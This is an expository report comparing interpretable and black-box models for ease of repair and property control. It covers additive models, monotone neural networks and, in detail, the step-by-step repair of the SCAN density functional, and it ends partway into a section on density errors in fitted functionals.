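# Interpretable and black-box models: which are easier to improve and to give chosen properties

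## The claim, its terms and its premises

A predictive model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. For example, it might turn a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure into a risk of dying, or the positions of a molecule's atoms into an energy. People build such rules in two ways. Some write down a formula in which each part has a job they can name. Others pick a very flexible formula, now usually a neural network with hundreds to billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and let an algorithm tune those numbers until the outputs match recorded data. Both kinds of model have faults, and people eventually want guarantees from both that nobody planned for at the start. Which kind is easier to repair, and which is easier to give a chosen property?

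An old and popular view is that models with understandable parts are easier both to improve and to give chosen properties, much as an engine is easier to work on if it can be taken apart. The opposing view is that opaque models improve faster, because more data and computing power take the place of insight.

### Terms

Call a model *structurally interpretable* if its separate parts each have a role that a person can state and check. The standard example in statistics is the generalized additive model:

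g(E[y]) = ω₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here x₁ to x_p are the inputs, E[y] is the expected output (for a yes-or-no outcome, its probability), ω₀ is a constant, and g is a fixed conversion, for instance from probabilities to scores that can be added. Each f depends on only one input. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that modellers usually divide a continuous input into bins, so that f becomes a step function with one value per bin. Anyone can plot the function for body temperature and see what a given temperature adds to the score.

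An *opaque model*, or black box, is a model whose parameters have no individually known role and were set by an algorithm that fitted the model's outputs to data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also counts a proprietary formula as a black box, which makes sense from the standpoint of the people it is used on. Secrecy alone does not make a model opaque in this report, because the issue here is repair, and the owner of a secret ten-line scorecard can repair it by hand.

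*Refinement* means removing a known fault, or raising accuracy, without losing what already works. *Property control* means giving a model a chosen property, such as never lowering a risk score when a risk factor rises. The two can conflict. If sicker patients happened to do better in part of the training data, the same change can make a model more accurate and remove the property.

### Readable is not the same as derived

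Whether a person can read a model is a separate question from whether the model was derived from theory or tuned to data, but people arguing about black boxes tend to conflate the two. An additive model fitted to hospital records is readable even if no physiology went into its curves. A neural network's structure can make it obey a physical law even though its individual weights remain unreadable.

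The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the world with it. An example from Zhong and colleagues shows that a model can provide the first without the second. In an additive model of intensive-care patients, the curve for one input, a measure of how well the lungs oxygenate the blood, had a deep dip at a value of around 330. The researchers drew 10,000 other additive models from their approximation of the set that fits the data almost equally well. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, but in some of the remaining 2,988 the curve jumped up at the same place. The bin containing the dip held about 0.012% of the patients, so the curve could take almost any value there without making the model less accurate. Readers of the original model therefore had no good reason to believe the dip, although it was easy to see.

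### The case for understandable parts

The case for models with understandable parts has two well-known statements, and they defend different sides of this divide.

*Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (Wentworth, 2019) uses "gears-level" for a model that describes the internal structure of a system, with parts that correspond to something in the world. A black-box method instead involves adjusting the inputs and keeping whatever works. Most people solve a maze, for example, by trying paths and backing out of dead ends, but one can also look for a long chain of walls with a single gap in it. Every shortest path through the maze then either starts and ends on the same side of the chain or goes through the gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so the search is wasted effort for a single trip. Over many trips with different starts and finishes, knowing the chain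 saves effort each time, which is why Wentworth calls such knowledge a capital investment.

The essay's marketing example is closer to real modelling. A firm that refinances car loans can run hundreds of tests on advertisements and page layouts, or it can study credit records to find out who its borrowers are and what happens to them. The tests are cheaper and their results are directly usable. But if the firm changes its advertising channel, different people see the advertisements and it has to start testing again, while a finding about how subprime borrowers behave probably still holds. Staying accurate on cases unlike those used for fitting is called *transfer*. Wentworth acknowledges that building gears-level models is "often prohibitively expensive".

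The essay's one experiment supports both sides. Groups of people shifted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error, but their predictions about untried settings barely improved. The essay's point is that they would have had to start again with a new ramp. But they did get the wheel to roll fast without understanding it, as a defender of black boxes would expect.

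One reader of the essay replied that the trade-off is partly a selection effect, because it appears only where both methods are competitive, and nobody designs a calculator by trying random arrangements of transistors. The author answered that engineers do use black-box optimizers on arithmetic circuits, often starting from a design they understand. Another reader pointed out that black-box methods carry over between fields rather well, since the same kind of neural network serves medicine and image recognition. The author agreed that the method carries over, but said that each model has to be refitted from the start when the system it describes changes. That answer is fair for networks trained from scratch on one task, but it applies less well to a large language model that its owner adapts to new tasks with a little further training.

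Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models are "much easier to troubleshoot and to use in practice". They reason that a modelling team fits a model, finds a problem in the data or in the measure of success, fixes it and fits again. A readable model lets the team see what to fix. With a black box, the team may find out only after deployment that the model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. If conditions then change, the team has to troubleshoot in a hurry with little information. Rudin and colleagues add that interpretable models need not be less accurate.

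They concede that interpretable models can be harder to build. The optimization problem may be computationally hard, it may take several rounds with domain experts to settle what "interpretable" should mean, and a readable model exposes problems in the data that then need attention, which delays deployment. Their evidence for the troubleshooting claim is a list of black-box failures, which offers some support but does not compare how long a given repair takes on each kind of model.

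So the essay's argument about transfer does not necessarily apply to a readable model tuned to data. The lung curve above was fully readable, but there was no reason to expect its dip to reappear in another hospital.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for structurally interpretable models runs like this:

1. Each part of the model has a known role.
2. So a person who sees a wrong output can trace it to the part that causes it (*fault location*).
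3. That person can change the part without upsetting the others (*separability*).
4. And a wanted property becomes a condition on the parts, which someone can show to hold for all inputs, not only for those tested (*checkability*).

The owner of an opaque model, by contrast, can only retrain it and sample its outputs.

Defenders of the rival claim can accept all four premises and reply that improvement requires a measure of error, plus enough examples and computing power to reduce it. On this view, if a model fails on some kind of case, its developers can add more cases of that kind. The best-known version is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". The claim is most plausible for images, sound and text, where even Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage. They report that on tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past strokes,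 most algorithms predict about equally well. The remaining disagreement is about what a change requires, how much else it breaks and whether anyone can guarantee the result.

The premises are less secure than they look, however, first because "interpretable" can mean several different things, as Lipton (2018) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model may be *simulatable*, meaning that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It may be *decomposable*, meaning that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. Or its training procedure may be transparent, meaning that one can prove it converges to a unique solution. A linear model with a great many inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Linear models are therefore not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and any claim about interpretability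 should first define the term.

This does not defeat the argument, because premise 1 requires only decomposability, and a person can correct one curve without holding a hundred in mind. A smaller point of Lipton's is a more serious problem. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. So what a part does depends on which other parts are in the model. Räz replies that this kind of fragility concerns the relation between model and world and does not affect our understanding of the function itself, because in an additive model the effect of changing one input does not depend on the values of the others. That is correct, but someone repairing a model needs to understand both the function and its relation to the world, since knowing that a coefficient is negative is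 of little help without knowing whether it should be.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides experimental evidence against premise 2. In its preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants saw models that behaved identically and differed only in the number of inputs and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should have. Visible workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because there was too much to take in. Premise 2 starts from an output already known to be wrong, whereas the participants had to notice the error themselves, but the evidence is still relevant because most repairs begin with someone noticing an error.

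Premise 3 is literally true of additive models. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which presents an editor for such models called GAM Changer, points out that each curve can be edited independently because the model merely adds the curves up. Editing one curve can still shift the predictions for a whole group, and the editor shows which other characteristics go with the affected cases. For example, changing the upper end of the curve for age affects women more than men, because women live longer. Separability is even weaker in a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Each question is readable, but changing the first one changes which cases reach all the questions below it.

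### Checking a property for all inputs

Structure has its clearest benefit in premise 4, and one can count how large it is. Suppose a model has ten inputs with 20 levels each, and its owner wants to show that the output never falls as the first input rises, whatever the values of the other nine.

In an additive model the other nine terms cancel. Raising x₁ from one level to the next changes the score by f₁(new level) − f₁(old level) and by nothing else. There are 20 levels, so 19 comparisons settle the matter. (The conversion g does not interfere, as long as it is increasing.)

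For an arbitrary function nothing cancels. The other nine inputs have 20⁹ combinations, about 5.1 × 10¹¹, and each combination needs its own 19 comparisons:

19 × 20⁹ ≈ 9.7 × 10¹²

At a million comparisons per second, this takes about 113 days, and a violation could go undetected if even one comparison is skipped. With an eleventh input it would take more than six years, while the additive model would still need only 19 comparisons.

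Many additive models in use also contain terms for pairs of inputs, which makes the cancellation only partial. If the first input has a pair term with each of the other nine, one can look for the worst case of each partner separately. This takes 19 × 9 × 20 = 3,420 differences, which a computer can still calculate almost instantly.

The owner of an opaque model has all its weights and can use them to reason about whole regions of inputs at once. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, describe how most verification tools push a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and enclose every possible output. The enclosure grows looser with every layer, and the exact methods scale poorly with the number of neurons. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*,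 also warn that certifying a finished network can take a prohibitive amount of computation. So the owner of a black box can do more than "retrain and sample" and can prove properties of the model, but the computation required rises steeply with the model's size.

And there are networks that need no check at all.

### Four routes to a property

A modeller can give a model a property *by construction*, which means choosing a form that keeps the property under every setting of the parameters. Sartor and colleagues describe the simplest way to ensure that a network's output never falls as its inputs rise. The modeller makes every weight non-negative, for instance by taking its absolute value, and places only functions that never fall between the layers. Each layer's output then never falls as its inputs rise, so neither does the output of the whole chain. Confirming this requires no comparisons,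 even though nobody knows what any individual weight is for. The four-step argument does not allow for a network that is both opaque and fully checkable.

With the most common in-between function, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, a network built this way can represent only convex functions, those that never bend downwards. Sartor and colleagues prove that this restriction disappears if successive layers use functions that flatten out on alternating sides. Three hidden layers are then enough to fit any finite set of points consistent with a never-falling function. Fingerhut and colleagues subtract one never-falling network from another, which yields a model that can both rise and fall. To bound its output over a whole box of inputs, they evaluate the two networks at the box's lowest and highest corners. The lower bound is the first network's output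 at the low corner minus the second's at the high corner, and the upper bound is the reverse. Accuracy dropped slightly on some of their tests. For an eight-layer model of a pendulum, for example, the share of variance explained fell from 0.993 to 0.987.

In *constrained fitting*, the modeller builds the property into the training objective, constraints or data. For example, the modeller can minimize the prediction error plus a penalty for each training case where the output would fall as the input rises. This takes little extra work and works with any network. But as Sartor and colleagues note, the penalty usually acts only on cases in the dataset. The property therefore holds near the data but may fail for an unusual patient, and the guarantee is often meant for such patients.

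*Editing* means changing a model's parts or internal states after training. Wang and colleagues describe a physician editing an additive model, fitted to the records of 26,564 children, that predicts which of them should receive treatment for sepsis. Between 104 and 105.5°F, the model's temperature curve had several small dips with no basis in physiology, so the model might not have flagged a feverish child whose temperature fell in one of them. Without retraining the model, the physician used a tool to replace that part of the curve with the closest step function that never decreases, giving more weight to bins with more patients. Researchers can edit neural networks too, but in 2022 Wang and colleagues judged that such edits affect only a small part of a network's behaviour and probably have unknown side effects.

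*By selection*, the modeller picks a model that already has the property from among equally accurate ones. Zhong and colleagues did this with diabetes data. The curve for blood pressure had a jump at around 60, and a user might want it to decrease throughout. They first approximated the set of additive models whose loss, the quantity that training minimizes, was within 1% of the best. Searching that set for a model with a steadily decreasing curve took 0.04 seconds. Approximating the set takes much longer, 300 to 1,100 seconds on three other datasets. The set also doesn't contain every shape a user might request. When the request was to remove the jump by raising the curve to the left of it, no model in the set had that shape, and the nearest one still had a small jump at 60.

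## Repairing a formula derived from physical conditions: the SCAN density functional

The additive models described so far are readable, but algorithms fitted their curves to data. SCAN is a readable formula that physicists derived largely from theory. It is used in density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of molecules and solids. SCAN had a serious numerical fault, which researchers repaired in steps, publishing the effect of each one. It is therefore a good test of whether understanding a model's parts helps people repair it, though a favourable one, since few models have parts that are so well understood.

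### Density functional theory in brief

Most properties of a molecule or solid depend on its electrons. Physicists can in principle calculate these properties by solving the Schrödinger equation, but each electron's behaviour depends on all the others, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of electrons. Density functional theory instead uses the electron density n, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space.

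Kaplan, Levy and Perdew (2022), in *Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms*, recount how this became possible. In 1964 Hohenberg and Kohn proved that one can find the lowest energy of a set of electrons by searching over densities alone. In 1965 Kohn and Sham gave a practical way to do it. Leaving aside the repulsion between the nuclei, they wrote the energy as a sum of four terms:

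E = T + V + U + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the electrostatic repulsion of the electron density with itself. Computers can calculate all three, but these terms ignore that an electron does not repel itself and that electrons tend to stay apart. The last term, the *exchange-correlation energy*, corrects for this. It is a small part of an atom's total energy, but it supplies most of the binding between atoms. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it from the density using rules called density functionals, and hundreds of these are in use.

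Although the true term is out of reach, physicists can prove things about it, and they call these proven properties *exact constraints*. For example, the correlation part of the energy is never positive, and it is zero for a single electron. Four other constraints matter for the repair of SCAN:

- *Uniform density.* For a gas of electrons with the same density everywhere, the functional must give the known energy.
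- *Coordinate scaling.* If someone shrinks the density by a factor λ in every direction, the exchange energy must become λ times as large.
- *Second-order gradient expansion.* Where the density varies slowly, the energy is that of a uniform gas plus corrections for how steeply the density changes. The leading correction must have the right size.
- *Fourth-order gradient expansion for exchange.* The next correction to the exchange energy must also have the right size.

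### How SCAN works

*Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew, 2015) introduced SCAN, a functional that calculates the energy at each point from the density, its slope and the electrons' kinetic energy at that point. SCAN was the first functional of this kind to satisfy all 17 known constraints that such functionals can satisfy.

Infinitely many formulas would satisfy the physical conditions, and SCAN still had seven free parameters. Sun and colleagues set these using what they call "appropriate norms", which are simple systems without chemical bonds, such as rare-gas atoms and a pair of argon atoms pressed close together. SCAN's predictions for molecules and solids therefore test whether it works on kinds of systems that were not used to set its parameters.

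The core of the formula is a switch between two simpler formulas:

ε = ε₁ + f(α)(ε₀ − ε₁)

Here ε is the energy at a point, ε₁ is a formula that works for slowly varying densities, and ε₀ is one that works where a single orbital (the state that one electron or a pair of electrons occupies) accounts for all the density. The switching function f equals 1 when α is 0, which selects ε₀, and equals 0 when α is 1, which selects ε₁. The variable α shows what kind of region the point lies in:

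α = (τ − τ_W) / τ_unif

In this ratio, τ is the kinetic energy density, τ_W is the value it would have with a single orbital, and τ_unif is the value it would have in a uniform gas of the same density. So α is 0 in a single covalent bond, close to 1 in a metal, and much larger than 1 between weakly bound molecules. A physicist can state and check the role of every part, as premise 1 requires.

The formula worked well on both molecules and solids. Sun and colleagues tested it on 223 molecules, mainly by predicting the energy needed to separate each molecule into atoms (its atomization energy). SCAN's average error was 5.7 kcal/mol, compared with 22.2 for PBE, a simpler functional that the Materials Project database used for 125,000 inorganic structures. M06-L, a functional with 35 parameters fitted to chemical data, did slightly better than SCAN, with an error of 5.2. On the lattice constants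 of 20 solids, which measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, SCAN's average error was 0.016 Å, compared with 0.059 for PBE and 0.069 for M06-L.

### Locating the fault

A program calculates the total energy by adding up the functional's values on a grid of points. Once the grid is fine enough, refining it further should not change the result. Furness, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Numerically Efficient r²SCAN meta-Generalized Gradient Approximation*, calculated the atomization energies of 226 molecules on seven grids and found that SCAN's average error varied unpredictably by a factor of about two. They could not be confident that even the finest grid was fine enough. The problem affected programs that describe electrons with functions centred on atoms, but SCAN worked well in VASP, a widely used program that describes them with waves.

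SCAN's potential, which measures how the energy responds to a small change in the electron density, also grew without limit in the outer regions of atoms, where the density is low. This made it hard to construct pseudopotentials, the simplified stand-ins that many programs need for an atom's inner electrons.

Researchers traced these problems to two parts of the formula. In *Construction of meta-GGA functionals through restoration of exact constraint adherence*, Furness, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) attribute the diverging potential to α. Its denominator, τ_unif, is proportional to n^(5/3), so as the density n falls, the sensitivity of α to the kinetic energy grows as n^(−5/3). The potential contains this sensitivity multiplied by an exchange energy that shrinks only as n^(4/3), so the product grows as n^(−1/3), without limit as n approaches zero.

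The other cause is the switching function. SCAN's designers made all its derivatives vanish at α = 1. This keeps ε₀ from contributing where the density varies slowly, so both gradient expansions are correct. But the function has to fall from 1 to 0, go flat, and then start falling again. The resulting twist in the energy makes the potential, which depends on derivatives, oscillate sharply wherever α passes through 1. A sparse grid captures only some of these oscillations. Plots for a xenon atom in both papers show plateaus and sharp swings at these points.

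This strongly supports premise 2, because the researchers could trace a wrong number to a particular denominator and a particular curve. But the curve's designers had made it flat to satisfy a constraint, so smoothing it risked breaking that constraint.

### The first repair and what it broke

In 2019 Bartók and Yates published rSCAN, a "regularized" SCAN. They added a constant of 0.0001 to the denominator of α, put the result through a further smoothing formula, and replaced the switching function with a smooth polynomial for values up to 2.5. These changes removed the grid problem and made pseudopotentials possible. According to Furness and colleagues, early tests suggested that rSCAN kept SCAN's accuracy. But Mejía-Rodríguez and Trickey then tested rSCAN more widely and found that its atomization energies were much less accurate. Its average error on the 226 molecules was 14.3 kcal/mol,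 compared with 6.1 for SCAN on the finest grid.

A short calculation shows one thing that went wrong. In a uniform gas, τ equals τ_unif and τ_W is zero, so α is exactly 1 and SCAN uses only ε₁, which has the correct gas energy built in. Take a gas with τ_unif = 0.001 in atomic units. The first smoothed variable in rSCAN is

(0.001 − 0) / (0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.909

and the further smoothing lowers it to 0.908. The switching function is then no longer zero, so rSCAN mixes in some of ε₀, which is the wrong formula for a gas. The added constant stays the same whatever the density, so the error grows as the gas gets thinner. At a density roughly like that of the outer electrons in solid sodium, Furness and colleagues find that the smoothed variable is only 0.719 and that the exchange energy is about 5% off. For a still thinner gas it is about 14% off.

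The constant also breaks coordinate scaling. Shrinking the density by a factor λ multiplies τ, τ_W and τ_unif by λ⁵, which cancels in SCAN's ratio, but 0.0001 remains 0.0001. And because the new polynomial has a slope at 1, ε₀ now contributes to slowly varying densities and spoils both gradient expansions. So rSCAN violates all four of the constraints listed above. (The 2021 paper counts five violations, apparently because it counts the second-order expansions for exchange and for correlation separately.)

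### The second repair

Furness and colleagues kept the smooth polynomial and changed the variable again. Their functional, r²SCAN, uses

ᾱ = (τ − τ_W) / (τ_unif + ητ_W), with η = 0.001

For the gas in the example, τ_W is zero, and the result is

(0.001 − 0) / (0.001 + 0.001 × 0) = 1

In the uniform gas, ᾱ equals 1 at every density and for every value of η, so it has the correct limit by construction. It also scales correctly, because every term in the ratio now grows by a factor of λ⁵. In the outer regions of an atom, the added term removes the divergence and eventually brings ᾱ down to zero. These results illustrate premise 4, since a few lines of algebra establish them for every possible density.

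The gradient expansion needed a separate correction. For a slowly varying density, the exchange energy relative to that of a uniform gas takes the form

F = 1 + μp + C(k − 0.174d)p

where p measures how steeply the density changes, μ = 10/81 is the coefficient that the constraint requires, d is the slope of the polynomial at ᾱ = 1, and C is a known number. The last term is the unwanted contribution of ε₀, together with a new constant k that the researchers were free to choose. Setting k = 0.174d, or about −0.163, makes the term vanish. They made a similar correction for correlation, and added a damping factor that turns both corrections off where the density is steep. To set the strength of the damping they used rare-gas atoms and an idealized metal surface, and again no molecules.

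The result satisfies three of the four listed constraints and hardly depends on the grid. Its average error on the 226 molecules was 5.5 kcal/mol in the 2020 paper and 5.9 in the follow-up, slightly lower than SCAN's 6.1.

In the follow-up paper, Furness and colleagues also built the functional one constraint at a time. An intermediate version, r++SCAN, has the new variable but not the gradient corrections, and r⁴SCAN adds the fourth constraint. The errors below are the averages they report for the 226 molecules and for the lattice constants of 20 solids.

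| Functional | Uniform density and scaling | Second-order expansion | Fourth-order expansion | Molecules (kcal/mol) | Solids (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | yes | yes | yes | 6.1 | 0.015 |
| rSCAN | no | no | no | 14.3 | 0.025 |
| r++SCAN | yes | no | no | 13.2 | 0.017 |
| r²SCAN | yes | yes | no | 5.9 | 0.027 |
| r⁴SCAN | yes | yes | yes | 7.7 | 0.025 |

Violation of the gas limit is the easiest to demonstrate, but it explains little of the loss of accuracy for molecules. Restoring the limit along with scaling reduced the molecular error by only about 1 kcal/mol, while correcting the second-order expansion more than halved it. The gas limit mattered more for solids. As expected from the algebra, the largest improvements from rSCAN to r++SCAN were for barium and strontium, soft metals whose outer electrons are thinly spread. Barium's error fell from 0.100 to 0.046 Å, while diamond's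 did not change.

But the correction that improved the results for molecules also raised the average error for solids from 0.017 to 0.027 Å. These distances are small, and Furness and colleagues regard all five functionals as comparably good on solids. Still, r²SCAN fixes SCAN's fault but loses some of its advantage on crystals.

### Restoring the fourth constraint

With r⁴SCAN, the researchers also restored the fourth-order expansion, so the functional satisfies every constraint that SCAN does, but the oscillations returned. For the second-order correction, they had used integration by parts, which leaves the total energy unchanged, to rewrite the troublesome quantity 1 − ᾱ in terms of the steepness p. This cannot be done at fourth order, so the correction has to depend on 1 − ᾱ directly. That dependence bends the energy curve near ᾱ = 1, where SCAN's twist had been. Furness and colleagues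 conclude that the fourth-order constraint is incompatible with smoothness within this kind of switching formula.

They were surprised that r⁴SCAN nevertheless gave stable results on sparse grids, and warn that this may not hold for every system. They were also surprised that it was less accurate than r²SCAN on molecules. It was more accurate on most of the systems used to set its parameters. For example, its average error for the energies of rare-gas atoms was 0.02%, against 0.10% for r²SCAN. One possible explanation they offer for its lower accuracy on molecules is that it needs two extra parameters.

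This limits premise 3. The switching function controls both the smoothness of the potential and the gradient expansion, and the researchers could separate the two only as far as second order. Knowing what each part did let them prove the conflict and find its source, but did not remove it. Furness and colleagues now suggest treating smoothness as something close to an eighteenth constraint, which means revising the list of requirements after seeing which functional worked best.

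### Cost of the repair and performance afterwards

Five years passed between SCAN and r²SCAN, and two of the three people who developed SCAN helped complete the repair. Nobody has timed an equivalent repair on an opaque functional, so we cannot tell from this case whether known parts made the work faster. The experts needed tests as well as algebra. Algebra was enough to establish in 2019 that rSCAN broke the uniform-gas limit, but it took calculations on hundreds of molecules to find that the functional had become worse, and a further series of functionals to identify which constraint was responsible.

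Ehlert, Huniar and colleagues (2020), in *r²SCAN-D4*, estimate that a calculation on a complex of 158 atoms takes about ten hours with SCAN and three and a half with the repaired functional, r²SCAN, for the same numerical accuracy. They combined each functional with D4, a correction for the weak long-range attraction between molecules, which no functional of this class can capture. On a collection of 55 chemistry test sets, the weighted average error was 8.6 kcal/mol for SCAN, 8.3 for rSCAN and 7.5 for r²SCAN. At the time, only one functional without the more computationally demanding "exact exchange" did better, and its developers had fitted it to data.

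r²SCAN still has several weaknesses. Without the D4 correction, its error on the same collection rises to 8.8 kcal/mol. It also underestimates the energy barriers of chemical reactions by about 7 kcal/mol on average, much as SCAN does. Sun and colleagues had already attributed that error to the whole class of functionals. Older and simpler functionals describe the magnetism of metallic iron more accurately. Furness and colleagues mention a modified r²SCAN that matches them by estimating τ from the density, but it is somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

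### Do the constraints buy accuracy?

The repair assumed that exact constraints are worth restoring. Kaplan and colleagues, one of whom helped develop SCAN, argue that a functional becomes more reliable across the huge range of possible systems as it satisfies more constraints, whereas one fitted to bonded molecules interpolates between them and may fail on anything different. Ehlert and colleagues provide some evidence for this from artificial molecules with very unusual bonding. The average error was 14.6 kcal/mol for r²SCAN and 17.3 for SCAN, while five fitted functionals had errors from 20.5 to 63.9. However, PBE, which also comes from constraints, had an error of 25.1, worse than the best fitted functional.

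Pederson and Burke (2023), in *The difference between molecules and materials*, question how much of this depends on the constraints. They tested LYP, a correlation functional that chemists have used in more than 100,000 applications, on an artificial two-electron density. It gave a correlation energy of about +53 kcal/mol, although the true value cannot be positive. This error can arise only where the density changes very steeply. In real atoms and molecules, such regions lie mostly in the thin outer tails and contribute almost nothing to the energy, and Pederson and Burke conjecture that no realistic density would produce the error. They also checked six conditions across many functionals and found that fitted functionals often satisfy them for realistic densities, even though nobody had imposed them.

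A guarantee for all inputs can thus cover many inputs that never occur, and it may reduce accuracy. Pederson and Burke report that when developers force fitted functionals to satisfy many conditions at every point, accuracy on molecules drops to about the level of functionals like SCAN. They also found that some of SCAN's good behaviour depends on its fitted parameters. SCAN satisfies an inequality for the correlation energy that its designers imposed only in extreme limits. Raising one parameter, which the designers set from a norm, from about 0.03 to above 0.2 makes the inequality fail, although the constraints they imposed still hold.

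Pederson and Burke do think constraints matter for solids. Chemists have large sets of accurate reference values for molecules, and fitting to these enforces the relevant conditions indirectly. Comparable data for solids are scarce, so constraints and norms have to take their place.

The SCAN series fits this account only in part. Restoring the uniform-gas limit and scaling helped solids much more than molecules. Correcting the second-order expansion helped molecules more than solids, and the gain for molecules was large. But accuracy for reaction barriers and weak interactions between molecules hardly changed from one functional to the next, and rSCAN did slightly better than SCAN on the 55 test sets even though rSCAN breaks constraints that SCAN satisfies. Sun and colleagues had warned in 2015 that a functional's error on atomization energies is a poor guide to its error on reaction energies,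 because few reactions of interest involve free atoms.

Constraints and data seem to be partial substitutes. SCAN and its successors use no data on molecules, so when they violate a constraint, nothing else in the formula makes up for it. Kaplan and colleagues note that M06-L also violates the second-order expansion. It still matched SCAN on the atomization energies of molecules, which its developers had used for fitting, but its error was about four times as large as SCAN's on the lattice constants of solids, which they had not used.

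## Giving fitted and neural density functionals the properties they lacked

M06-L, the functional that matched SCAN on molecules but not on solids, belongs to the Minnesota family, which the chemist Donald Truhlar and his co-workers have been developing since the 2000s. They tune dozens of coefficients in these functionals until the calculated energies match reference values. In *MN15*, Yu, He and colleagues (2016) presented a later member of the family as accurate for a broad range of molecules, including those that no single arrangement of electrons describes well. That functional's training data included reaction barriers, bond energies of transition metals and excitation energies of atoms, according to *Structure and dynamics of liquid water from ab initio simulations*.

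In simplified form, MN15 is a sum:

E_xc = c₁B₁ + c₂B₂ + … + c₅₉B₅₉

Each B is an energy calculated from the density and the orbitals, and each c is a fitted coefficient. One of the terms is exact exchange, which makes MN15 a *hybrid* functional. The terms have a physical motivation, but nobody can say what c₃₁ ought to be or recognize a wrong value by looking at it. MN15 is therefore an opaque model, even though all its coefficients fit on one page.

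### Better energies, worse densities

A calculation yields the lowest energy and the density that has this energy, called the *self-consistent* density. This density determines other properties, such as the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule. The exact functional would give the correct energy and density. Developers worked mainly on energies and assumed that densities would improve too.

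In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional* (2017), Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues tested this assumption on 128 functionals. They calculated the densities of 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons and compared them with densities from coupled-cluster theory, which is much more accurate but takes much more computation. They compared the density itself, its steepness and its Laplacian, a measure of curvature, according to the abstract of a talk by Medvedev. Newer functionals gave better densities until the early 2000s, and then densities got worse. The researchers blamed functionals with flexible forms and few physical constraints. Two of the researchers, Sun and Perdew, had designed SCAN, so the result favoured their own approach.

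Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, objected that ten of the 14 atoms and ions had charges between +3 and +8. Their electrons are packed into a very small space, at densities that ordinary chemistry does not produce. All nine functionals that had strayed came from a single research group, and the study had taken its energy errors from benchmarks of molecules rather than from the same ions. When Kepp calculated energies for the ions, he found that energy errors increased almost linearly with density errors.

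Medvedev and his co-authors replied that they had chosen the ions to expose internal problems in the functionals, and that the straight line was to be expected because both errors grow with nuclear charge. Mezei, Csonka and Kállay (2017) summarize this exchange in *Electron density errors and density-driven exchange-correlation energy errors* and report their own test of 20 functionals. They added ten small molecules, such as water and carbon monoxide, and used more accurate reference densities. They confirmed the broad conclusion but disagreed on details. They also cite a study of two-atom molecules by Brorsen and colleagues, in which errors in densities and atomization energies were correlated for several functionals but not for some recent, heavily fitted hybrids.

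The ranking of individual functionals is less secure. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (Sim, Song and Burke, 2018) points out that it depends on how one measures density error. If one compares densities only at the points where PBE's density crosses the exact one, PBE comes first. A similar choice can put any of the 128 functionals first, or even a functional that leaves out exchange and correlation.

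### How a fit to energies permits bad densities

Let E be the exact energy functional and Ẽ an approximate one, and let n be the exact density and ñ the self-consistent density of Ẽ. The error of a calculation then has two parts:

Ẽ[ñ] − E[n] = (Ẽ[n] − E[n]) + (Ẽ[ñ] − Ẽ[n])

The first bracket is the *functional error*, the error that remains even on the exact density. The second is the *density-driven error*, the change in energy from moving to the wrong density. It is never positive, because ñ is by definition the density with the lowest approximate energy.

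Suppose a functional overestimates a molecule's energy by 5 kcal/mol on the exact density, and its own density lowers the energy by 5. The total error is zero. A fit that uses only energies treats this functional as perfect, although its density is wrong and the two errors may not cancel in the next molecule. (In a reaction energy, the density-driven errors of the starting materials and products are subtracted from each other, so what remains can have either sign.)

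A functional can also have nearly correct energies but a wrong density, because the density depends on the functional's slope. Sim, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Improving results by improving densities*, give the example of a stretched bond. The exact energy has a sharp corner at each whole number of electrons, which forces a whole number of electrons onto each fragment of the molecule. A smooth curve can stay close to such a corner and still have a very wrong slope near it. Most functionals are smooth there, so they spread charge too widely when bonds are stretched.

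### Adding the density to the fit

An obvious remedy is to include the density in the fitting target. Developers would then have to repeat a full calculation for every molecule each time they changed the coefficients, because the density is a result of that calculation. Some groups did this, and the largest such fit used 26 energies and 21 molecules.

Chen, Truhlar and He (2026), in *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, found a way to predict the density without running the full calculation. Truhlar and He had also helped develop MN15. The method starts from an accurate density and the orbitals that produce it. A wrong functional changes this density by mixing some of the occupied orbitals with empty ones. For one such pair, the energy changes by approximately

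2Fκ + Δκ²

where κ is the amount of mixing, Δ is the energy gap between the two orbitals, and F, which depends on the functional, sets the slope of the energy where mixing starts. The energy is lowest at κ = −F/Δ. If F is zero for every pair, the functional leaves the accurate density alone. Otherwise the values of κ show what density the functional would produce, and the fit can limit its distance from the accurate one.

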